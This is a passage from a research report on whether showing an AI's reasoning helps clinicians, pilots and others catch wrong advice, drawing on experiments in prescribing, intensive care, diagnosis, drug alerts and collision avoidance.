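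There is often no single correct antidepressant, so five experts graded 24 treatment options for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's score is the average grade of the drugs they chose.

The recommendations came with one of these:

- No explanation.
- A placebo, which said only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes.
- Four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction.
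- Prescribing rules relevant to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

The placebo was there to test whether people trust advice more merely because some reason accompanies it.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient's features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

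The clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation. Wrong recommendations lowered the average to 0.299, and correct ones raised it to 0.384, though the increase was not statistically significant.

In the comparisons of single explanation types, clinicians scored significantly lower than they did unaided only when wrong advice came with the patient's features. The features may not have made the wrong advice more persuasive, though, because the confidence interval for that score (0.214 to 0.310) overlaps heavily with the one for wrong advice without an explanation (0.250 to 0.345). It is safer to conclude that none of the explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice.

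When the advice was wrong, clinicians did best with the prescribing rules, but the advantage over no explanation was only 0.03 and could easily be chance. The rules included reasons to avoid particular drugs, which gave clinicians something to check the recommendation against. If the advantage is real, it fits the idea from the convoy experiments that an explanation helps when it adds useful facts.

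Someone who always took the recommended drug would have scored 0.667. The clinicians scored 0.356 with recommendations, almost the same as they scored alone, so they must have turned down a lot of good advice. The explanations didn't lead them to accept more of it. One reason may be that the researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, to stop clinicians from forming a view of how reliable the advice was. The experiment therefore shows how clinicians treat an unfamiliar tool, whereas the doctor with the dosing tool has six years of good experience with it.

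### What intensive-care doctors look at

A group at Imperial College London studied drug doses in patients with sepsis. These patients often need intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, but experts don't agree on the best dose for each patient.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions, but not whether the changes were improvements. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed for 16 patients on a computer. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggested dose, or that dose with a list of the factors that had influenced it most. Adding the list did not give the AI's advice more influence. The suggestion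 alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with 85 when the list was included, and the shifts in vasopressor dose were equal. Several doctors commented that the listed factors didn't seem physiologically plausible.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the same group (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) then studied 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The doctors examined six "patients", all played by the same mannequin, with a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher acting as the nurse. They chose their doses, saw the AI's recommendation on a large screen and could then change their doses. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and for two patients the recommended dose was dangerously high or low.

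The doctors also said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

If letting a recommendation go ahead counts as accepting it, the hit rate is 71% and the false-alarm rate is 17%. That gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about +0.2, which means these doctors could tell good advice from bad fairly well and leaned slightly towards rejecting advice overall.

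The task was easier than ordinary hospital work because the unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients. They had also just chosen a dose themselves. A doctor who has decided on a modest amount of vasopressor will notice a recommendation for several times as much without needing an explanation. The doctor with the dosing tool can't make that comparison because they haven't chosen a dose of their own.

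The screen showed four explanations with every recommendation: the AI's estimate of how much better its dose was than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the patient's risk of death, the five most important inputs, and the three past cases that had most influenced the system. No group saw the recommendations without the explanations, so the acceptance figures can't show how much the explanations affected acceptance. The doctors' eye movements give some indication.

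*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings from the 19 doctors whose tracking glasses had worked. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot.

| | Safe recommendation | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average fixations on the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Average fixations on each explanation | 75 | 94 |

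The doctors looked at the screen much more when the recommendation was unsafe, but almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself, and the increase for the explanations was not significant. The number of fixations also had no clear relationship with how much the AI changed a doctor's prescription. The study therefore found no evidence that looking at an explanation predicted rejecting bad advice. The doctors also did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often after an unsafe recommendation. They seem to have rejected the dose because it looked wrong, without investigating why the system had proposed it.

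Two features of the study weaken the result. Fixations on the explanations rose by a quarter, but with 19 doctors the study was too small to tell whether this was chance. More importantly, the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so they couldn't help doctors tell which it was, and doctors had little to gain from studying them longer. The study is good evidence that doctors can reject an outrageous dose without help from an explanation, but much weaker evidence about whether they would read and use one that exposed a subtle error.

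Nagendran and colleagues describe how an explanation is supposed to protect people from unsafe advice. The doctor reads the explanation, notices a flaw in it or finds nothing that would justify the advice, and rejects the advice. They cite an experiment with non-clinicians that suggests the last step may fail. Participants followed advice more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference.

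### Advice from language models

Language models give fluent, confident reasons for their advice, and these may persuade people even when they don't reflect how the model reached its answer. Sánchez considers it plausible that this fluency makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested the idea directly. A direct test would give some physicians only the model's conclusion and others the conclusion with its reasons. The trials described here test the effect of the conclusion and reasons together.

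An early and widely discussed trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, suggested that physicians would hardly use a language model's advice. It compared physicians who had a model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, and that the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for the others. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

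Later trials found larger benefits. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US physicians watched an actor play a patient with chest pain and answered four questions about the case. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4 or could question the model themselves, and could then revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. The trial used a single case with no planted errors. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from having a second chance.

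In the same trial, the researchers checked that GPT-4's advice stayed consistent during the study, which ended in August 2023. But when they repeated the case in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. The stress test is the less cautious option, and most of the physicians had chosen it before they saw any advice.

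*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested how wrong advice affects physicians who might be expected to resist it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, which about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group, and those physicians scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning than the group whose suggestions were error-free.

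Physicians with 20 hours of training can still be misled by the AI, even when they are free to ignore it. The trial had no untrained group, so it did not measure whether the training helped.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing accuracy cues alongside AI advice in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% CI 1.4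 to 13.9).

The traffic light is closer to a second opinion on whether the advice is right than to an explanation, because it gives no reasons. In the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, a label showing the adviser's own confidence made people more cautious but not more accurate. The traffic light may have worked better because it came from other models, whose answers could differ from ChatGPT's when ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Other explanations are possible, since the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, and the overall score doesn't show whether they caught more errors or accepted more good advice.

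Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes a model really makes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment without planted errors, so any mistakes were the AI's own. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who were hard to diagnose. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The team's affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

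To measure overreliance, the researchers also ran the assistant silently in the background of the unassisted consultations, so they knew what it would have suggested. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Without the background run, an experimenter might have blamed the AI for all the matching errors in the assisted group, when more than two-thirds of them would probably have occurred anyway. The visible suggestion may have misled some doctors, but the 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

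### Trainees and wrong advice

Physicians in training seem to be at greater risk. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, asked 20 radiology residents to recommend what to do next in 15 invented breast-imaging cases. The residents read reports of the findings, without images, along with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. The estimate was deliberately wrong in about half the cases.

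| | Right recommendation when the AI was right | Right recommendation when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the cancer cases, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 4 in the right estimates and 3 in the wrong ones, while the advanced residents' confidence dropped from 5 to 1. Apparently the early-stage residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, but not enough knowledge to act on them. All of the advanced residents had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so specific training may matter more here than years of experience.

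That contrast is sharper than the one Dratsch and colleagues found. In their study, even very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. Reading an image is harder than judging a written report that already states the findings, and a clear report may be enough for a well-trained reader to see that the AI's estimate doesn't fit the findings.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool that shows users the evidence for its suggested diagnosis. It underlines the sentences in a child's records that describe behaviours relevant to autism, labels each with a diagnostic criterion, and suggests a diagnosis based on how many criteria it has found. Twenty-one clinicians each assessed four real cases from anonymised records, two with the tool and two without.

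Trainees reached the correct diagnosis 69% of the time when the tool was right and 0% of the time when it was wrong. For clinicians who had finished their training, the figures were 56% and 67%. Confidence was high whether or not the tool was right. Overall accuracy was 57% with the tool and 67% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only about ten decisions involved wrong advice, and trainees made fewer than half of them, so the figure of 0% is very imprecise. Still, this tool offers much of what people want from displayed reasoning, and it didn't protect the trainees from wrong advice. The underlining draws attention to the sentences that the software marked as relevant. A behaviour that the software misses gets no underline, and one that it mislabels looks as official as the rest. Someone who knows autism well can assess the text without relying on the colours, but a trainee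 may depend on them.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians often say they want explanations. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 studies of trust in medical AI and lists explainability among the main factors for groups as different as Dutch obstetrics staff and British radiographers. Physicians in the chest-pain trial wanted chatbots to be more open about their reasoning and to cite evidence. In a survey included in the review of imaging methods, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for being understandable and trustworthy, but the same review includes the neurosurgeons whose accuracy hardly changed when they saw a map.

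These preferences have predicted behaviour poorly. In the simulated ward, doctors rated the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how often they looked at each explanation. They rated the list of past cases far below the rest, at 1.4, although it attracted the most attention relative to its size on the screen. It also had the most text to read. In the earlier computer experiment with 86 doctors, ratings were around 2 out of 5 and didn't predict whether a doctor would follow the explained advice.

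Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning considered the recommendations more helpful but used them less. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar at all. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident and slightly less accurate.

Clinicians may still have good reasons to want explanations. They may want to tell a patient why they chose a drug, learn something from the tool or defend the decision later, and an accuracy score measures none of these. But their preference isn't evidence that explanations help them catch errors. They may prefer explanations partly because explanations make them feel they understand the advice, whether or not it is sound. Leroy and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations made clinicians more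 confident without making them more accurate.

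## What displayed reasoning costs in time and attention

A panel showing the reasoning behind a recommendation takes up time and screen space whether or not it helps, and on a busy ward that leaves less of both for other things. Clinicians may still have good reasons to want the panel, even if it doesn't help them catch errors.

### Where the costs come from

The most obvious drawback of displayed reasoning is the time it takes to read. If the dosing panel takes 15 seconds to read and the doctors on a ward use the tool 200 times a day, reading it every time would take them a combined 50 minutes a day.

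Doctors who ignore the reasoning panel still have to look past it. Suppose someone searches a screen for one number, spending 0.3 seconds on each figure in no particular order. With 12 figures on the screen, the search takes about 2 seconds on average. If a panel adds 18 more, it takes about 4.7 seconds. People who know the layout are much faster because they look straight at the right place. A panel that stays in the same place and keeps the same size therefore slows people down less than one that moves or changes size.

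A panel that opens by itself can also interrupt. If it appears just as the doctor is about to check the patient's allergies, the doctor has to spend time on the panel and then remember what came next, and people sometimes resume at the wrong step.

Displayed reasoning can also increase or reduce how much a doctor has to remember. If the panel shows today's kidney result but the earlier ones are on a different screen, the doctor has to remember one number while looking for the others. Showing them side by side removes that burden. Van de Merwe and colleagues argue that transparency in general has this benefit, because people don't have to hold in mind information they can see directly.

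Finally, people habituate, meaning they respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A doctor who habituates to the panel and skims it spends less time on it but also benefits less from it, and may give a rare warning there the same half-second glance as the lines that never change.

### How researchers measure the cost

The best-known questionnaire for rating workload is the NASA Task Load Index, which covers six aspects of a task, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. It takes too long to fill in during the task, so people answer afterwards from memory. A quicker method is to ask for a single rating every half-minute or so, although asking interrupts the task.

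Another method is to give people a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If they respond more slowly when a panel is on the screen, the panel is probably using some of their mental capacity. The method works only if both tasks draw on the same capacity. Listening for a tone, for example, might reveal little about the demands of a mainly visual panel.

Eye trackers record where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen with mental effort but also react to light, so a bright new panel can change the result. Long looks are ambiguous too, because the information could be confusing or there could just be more of it.

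In van de Merwe's review, only two experiments found that transparency increased workload. One used eye tracking and found longer fixations on the fuller displays. In the other, people gave higher ratings on the NASA questionnaire, mainly for physical demand, and the experimenters thought this came from the extra text to read. The remaining experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

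The capacity coefficient is a more mathematical measure. It compares how quickly people respond to something when it is their only task with how quickly they respond when they have another task too. One version of it is:

C(t) = log F_alone(t) / log F_together(t)

F(t) is the share of responses that people make within t seconds. C is 1 if the extra task makes no difference, less than 1 if it slows people down and more than 1 if it speeds them up. Suppose a nurse responds to 80% of alarms within two seconds when only watching a monitor, but to 64% when there is also a panel to read. Then C at two seconds is log 0.80 / log 0.64, or 0.5.

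Researchers can repeat the calculation for other response times. This might show that the panel hardly affects the nurse's quickest responses but makes the slow ones much slower, a difference that would not be visible in a comparison of averages. Fallon, Blaha and colleagues (2019), in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, proposed using the measure to study displays of reasoning. They demonstrated the method with data from one participant, so their results don't show how much time and attention such displays usually take.

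### Why a low workload rating can mislead

Ratings are the most common of these measures, but they can miss the most important problem, which is competition between tasks for the same mental resources. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, concluded from three experiments that ratings mostly follow the number of tasks people are doing and are less sensitive than performance to this competition. An anaesthetist might therefore not experience a panel next to a patient's monitor as an extra task, even if the panel competes for visual attention.

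*Design of Proactive Interaction for In-Vehicle Robots Based on Transparency* describes this kind of mismatch in driving. When an in-car robot gave extra spoken information during a task involving a phone call, drivers reported more positive emotions and a lower workload, but they were worse at controlling the car's sideways position. The researchers suspected from the drivers' eye movements that the robot was distracting them.

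Nuclear crews who had separate screens about the automation reported no extra workload, but they noticed fewer deviations in the plant. In the experiment by Loft and colleagues, people shown fuller reasoning rated their workload the same but verified less of the advice. A low workload rating can even be a sign of trouble, because someone who stops checking has less to do. A hospital that tests a panel should record how quickly staff notice a change in the patient, as well as how busy they felt.

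### Army aviators with four tasks at once

Most of the vehicle experiments gave people a single decision to make at a time. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested transparency on people who were already busy. They recruited 24 qualified US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, and had them do four tasks at once on a computer:

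- press a joystick button within five seconds when a light came on
- listen for their own call sign and set a radio as instructed
- keep a drifting circle on a target with the joystick
- pump fuel between tanks to keep two of them near a set level.

An automated system could take over any of these tasks, and it performed them about as well as a novice or slightly better. Software estimated the pilot's workload from what was happening in the four tasks, and the system used this estimate to decide when to help. Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions. In two, an extra panel displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would step in, and let the pilot adjust some settings. In the other two, the pilot saw only the switches for the automation. The researchers also varied whether the system suggested a handover or imposed it.

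According to the study's summary, the panel increased workload and made pilots worse at multitasking and monitoring the lights. The summary also reports that, in sessions without the panel, pilots better understood the situation and better anticipated what would happen next. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding this kind of information by default and providing it on demand or in training.

The study's tables support only part of this. The averages below combine sessions with suggested handovers and sessions with imposed ones. Partial η² measures effect size on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing the variation due to the panel with the variation left unexplained.

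| | Without the panel | With the panel | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | 0.00 |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.03 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Score for monitoring the lights | 65.2 | 67.5 | 0.46 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The pilots' workload ratings were nearly the same with and without the panel. Higher is better in the last four rows, so multitasking, monitoring and projection were better with the panel, and only comprehension was worse. The summary seems to have three of these four results backwards.

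Two of them probably result from a sign change. Vogl and colleagues multiplied the performance scores by −1 so that higher numbers would always mean higher workload, so their table lists multitasking efficiency as −0.63 without the panel and −0.80 with it. The first number is higher, which should mean higher workload and worse multitasking without the panel, but they appear to have read it as better multitasking. They did not reverse the projection scores. Their conclusion says transparency supports projection, which contradicts their summary.

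The summary's main evidence for a higher workload is a test that combined ten measures and found a significant difference between the displays (p = 0.002, η² = 0.35). This kind of test can detect a difference, but the individual measures are needed to show which display was harder to use. Unless the table or its scoring note is wrong, they don't show that the display with the panel was harder.

A partial η² of 0.46 reflects how consistent a difference is as well as how big it is, so it doesn't necessarily mean the difference is large. The monitoring score depends on how much of the allowed time is left when the pilot presses the button (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024, *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*). If the gain of 2.3 points came entirely from speed, the pilots responded about a tenth of a second sooner.

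With the panel visible, comprehension fell from 0.70 to 0.57 when the system imposed its handovers, but only from 0.85 to 0.82 when it suggested them. One comprehension question was about which tasks the automation had performed in the previous round, so pilots with more information about the automation were sometimes less aware of what it had done. Pilots also looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often when the panel was visible, but their tracking scores were about the same with or without it.

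The students in the vehicle task reported a slightly lower workload with fuller reasoning, while the pilots' ratings stayed the same. One plausible explanation is that the students' charts did part of the task by showing the comparison they had to make between two vehicles. The pilots' panel explained when the automation would step in, but it didn't help them tune a radio. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their display reduced workload because it used icons and graphics, whereas many earlier ones used text. No experiment has compared these explanations directly, and results from 24 pilots on a simplified desktop task aren't enough to establish what would happen in a helicopter.

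### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

Even people with only one task may not have time to use the reasoning. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the vehicle task. Twelve seconds is tight, since people in the 131-student experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* took an average of 11 or 12 seconds to reach a correct decision when they had 25.

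With the shorter time limit, people used the advice less accurately, caught fewer of its errors and reported a higher workload. Seeing fuller reasoning made them more accurate overall, but it did not reduce the harm done by time pressure.

Some invented figures show how both can be true. Suppose that people with the simpler display make the right choice 85% of the time when they have 25 seconds and 78% when they have 12. With the fuller display, the figures are 90% and 83%. Hurried people still do better with the reasoning than without it, but hurrying lowers their accuracy by seven points with either display.

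The result therefore only weakly supports hiding the reasoning whenever time is short. It gives a stronger reason not to use a panel to make up for a staff shortage. The benefit might also disappear with a shorter time limit, since 12 seconds is enough to glance at a bar chart but three perhaps isn't.

### Medication alerts

For decades, hospitals have displayed reasons in a more intrusive way. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact, the software may open a window that names the drugs, describes the danger, and requires a response before the doctor can continue. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

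Many of those overrides were probably right. A patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, for example. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that clinicians in outpatient care had overridden about 53% of some 157,000 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half to be appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about kidney function, and clinicians overrode 78% of the kidney function alerts. A doctor who dismisses one of these may therefore be making the kind of mistake that the dosing panel is meant to prevent.

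People usually call this alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two problems, getting too many alerts at once and seeing the same ones again. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians and reported in 2017 that the clinicians were less likely to accept a reminder when they received more of them in a visit, and when more of their reminders were repeats for the same patient. Their response to newly introduced alerts didn't decline over time. If that holds generally, familiarity alone may reduce acceptance less than a steady supply of alerts that contain nothing new.

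Reducing the number of alerts can make prescribing safer. In a trial of 9,887 patients that Tinka Bakker and colleagues published in 2024, nine Dutch intensive-care units switched off alerts about drug interactions that matter little in intensive care, where staff already monitor patients closely. The rate at which patients received high-risk drug combinations then fell by 12% (95% CI 5% to 18%). Doctors probably paid more attention to the remaining alerts because a larger share of them was relevant.

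Sorting alerts by severity also seems to help. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One interrupted doctors in the same way for every alert. The other blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted for moderate ones and displayed the mildest without interrupting. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderate alerts at the second hospital and 10% at the first. They also accepted all of the most severe alerts at the second hospital, but the software gave them no way to refuse those.

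Blocking a prescription can hurt patients. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that made it very hard to prescribe a particular antibiotic with the blood thinner warfarin. Clinicians dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with about 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

An always-on panel doesn't stop anyone from working, so these studies probably overstate how much it would interrupt clinicians. The dosing panel is likely to take less time and attention than an alert, but it is also likely to be easier to overlook, because clinicians must at least click to dismiss an alert.

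### Collision avoidance in the air

Flight crews are expected to follow a machine's advice without reviewing its reasons when a midair collision threatens. Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft to work out their distance, altitude and closing speed. If another aircraft gets too close, TCAS first alerts the crew. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as a voice repeating "climb", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The cockpit display shows which rates of climb or descent are safe.

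Crews learn to respond to the first advisory within five seconds. A typical response is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second). If the advisory comes 30 seconds before the closest approach and the pilot starts to climb five seconds later, the aircraft gains nearly 600 feet. If the pilot first reads a panel for another 15 seconds, it gains only about 200 feet.

Coordination between aircraft is another reason, besides time, to follow the advisory at once. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems ensure that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. A crew that reviews its advisory and chooses a different manoeuvre, even for sensible reasons, may fly into the path of an aircraft that is following its own advisory.

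The scrutiny therefore has to happen before and after the flight. Before regulators approve the system, engineers test its logic on huge numbers of simulated encounters and estimate how much it reduces the risk of collision. Pilots learn in training what the system can detect and practise the manoeuvres until they can perform them promptly. In an emergency, they need only a short command and a target on an instrument. Afterwards, investigators can use flight recorders and radar data to reconstruct what happened.

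Some evidence supports explaining a system in advance. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions in a simulated ship task. People followed the aid's advice more and performed better when the instructions beforehand explained which features of the situation it used. In a second experiment, displaying the aid's confidence next to each recommendation brought no benefit. The two experiments also provided different information, so timing may not explain the different results.

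On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany because one crew followed its onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) and the other followed an air traffic controller. The passenger jet, a Russian Tupolev, carried 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and the cargo jet, a Boeing, carried a crew of two. Both were flying at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations, with some of his equipment out of service for maintenance, and noticed the conflict late.

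About 43 seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the climb advisory, but the controller, who didn't know about either advisory, repeated his instruction, and the crew kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended, and all 71 people died.

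Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The documents available to the Tupolev's crew did not make clear that a TCAS advisory should override a controller's instruction. The crew had less than 40 seconds to work out which instruction to trust.

It might have helped the pilots to see one part of the system's reasoning, that the other aircraft had been instructed to descend. A full account of how TCAS predicts a collision would have been useless by then. But pilots who have learned in advance which instruction to follow don't need to read any reasoning, and international rules now require them to follow the TCAS advisory even if a controller says otherwise.

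Engineers also changed the system after studying past encounters, which pilots have no time to do in the cockpit. A later version is better at detecting when one aircraft isn't following its advisory, and can then reverse the instruction to the other. It also replaced the command "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by manoeuvring the wrong way.

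If the crew isn't meant to review the advice, there is also a case for letting the aircraft act on it. Airbus has developed an autopilot function that flies the manoeuvre while the pilots monitor it.

An automated defibrillator similarly analyses a patient's heart rhythm and tells a bystander whether to deliver a shock, without explaining why. The US Food and Drug Administration also treats time-critical software as a special case when it regulates decision support. But the dosing tool has little in common with TCAS. The doctor usually has minutes rather than seconds, and no second system depends on an immediate response. TCAS also measures the other aircraft's position about once a second, while the dosing tool may be using a blood test from three weeks ago.

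## When showing the reasoning is worth its cost

A doctor setting a dose usually has time to read a panel showing the reasoning behind a tool's recommendation. Whether the panel is worth reading depends largely on how much time and effort it takes to check that the recommendation is right. Without a panel, the doctor has to open the laboratory record, find the patient's weight and look up the guideline, which is about as much work as setting the dose unaided. A busy doctor who trusts the tool will usually skip the check. The doctor might do it if a panel cut the time from two minutes to ten seconds, but probably wouldn't if the panel took two minutes to understand or left the doctor no surer of the dose.

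On this account, people engage with an explanation when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the problem alone. This would explain why some experiments find that explanations make people less likely to accept wrong advice and many others don't.

### Reviews, logic questions and mazes

Many early studies found that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people, even when the people had its help. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore raise their accuracy, whether or not they understood the explanation.

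The study recruited 1,626 online workers for tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Some workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the US law-school admission test. Workers with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for the answer to the logic question.

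On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks, even when a person had written the explanations or chosen the highlights.

The small overall change combined two opposite effects. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions they made people less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. In a sample of workers' accounts of what they did, 138 said they used the explanations, but only 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

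Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking explanations like these took too much effort compared with doing the task, so they chose a task where they could vary the effort of each. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, and others also saw the path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

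| Change | Effect on acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Highlighting the path in a small or medium maze | No clear change |
| Highlighting the path in a large maze (50 squares by 50) | Fell |
| Writing the path as directions ("left, up, right") instead of highlighting it | Rose, to about the level with no explanation |
| Turning the path blue once it crossed a wall | Fell to zero, among 15 people |
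| Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents | Fell |

These results from four studies mostly fit the verification-cost account. The path saves little work in a small maze, which is easy to solve anyway, and a lot in a large one. The account also predicted an improvement in the medium maze, which didn't appear. In a fifth study, people could give up part of their pay to get the explanation. They gave up about 19 credits more, out of 100, for a highlighted path than for written directions.

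The maze was an unusually favourable test because every wrong suggestion came with a visible break in the path, so anyone who traced the path carefully would find the error. The dosing panel gives no comparable sign of most errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their explanations were ideal and that little was at stake.

### What makes an explanation checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve individual decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It lists 29 results from published experiments. In five, the explanation made verification possible, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. They also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three, they did so even when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for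 themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already known.

Explanations in the same format can differ in how easy they are to check. Fok and Weld compare two cases in which an AI highlights text. In one, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace as Ulm. A reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the other, the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted words are a credible reason for the wrong answer, and a reader has to go through the whole review to find that out.

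The dosing panel shows current figures for weight and kidney function, which nearly determine the dose. It also lists the most influential factors, but that list can look sensible whether the dose is right or wrong.

Some checks can also refute a reason without refuting the answer. If the AI's route goes through a wall, the route fails, but the exit might still be the right one. Similarly, an old kidney result doesn't prove the dose wrong, and ordering another test takes much longer than reading the panel. Other recommendations can't be checked when the decision has to be made. A judge can confirm that a risk tool used the right age and criminal record, but not whether the defendant will be arrested again.

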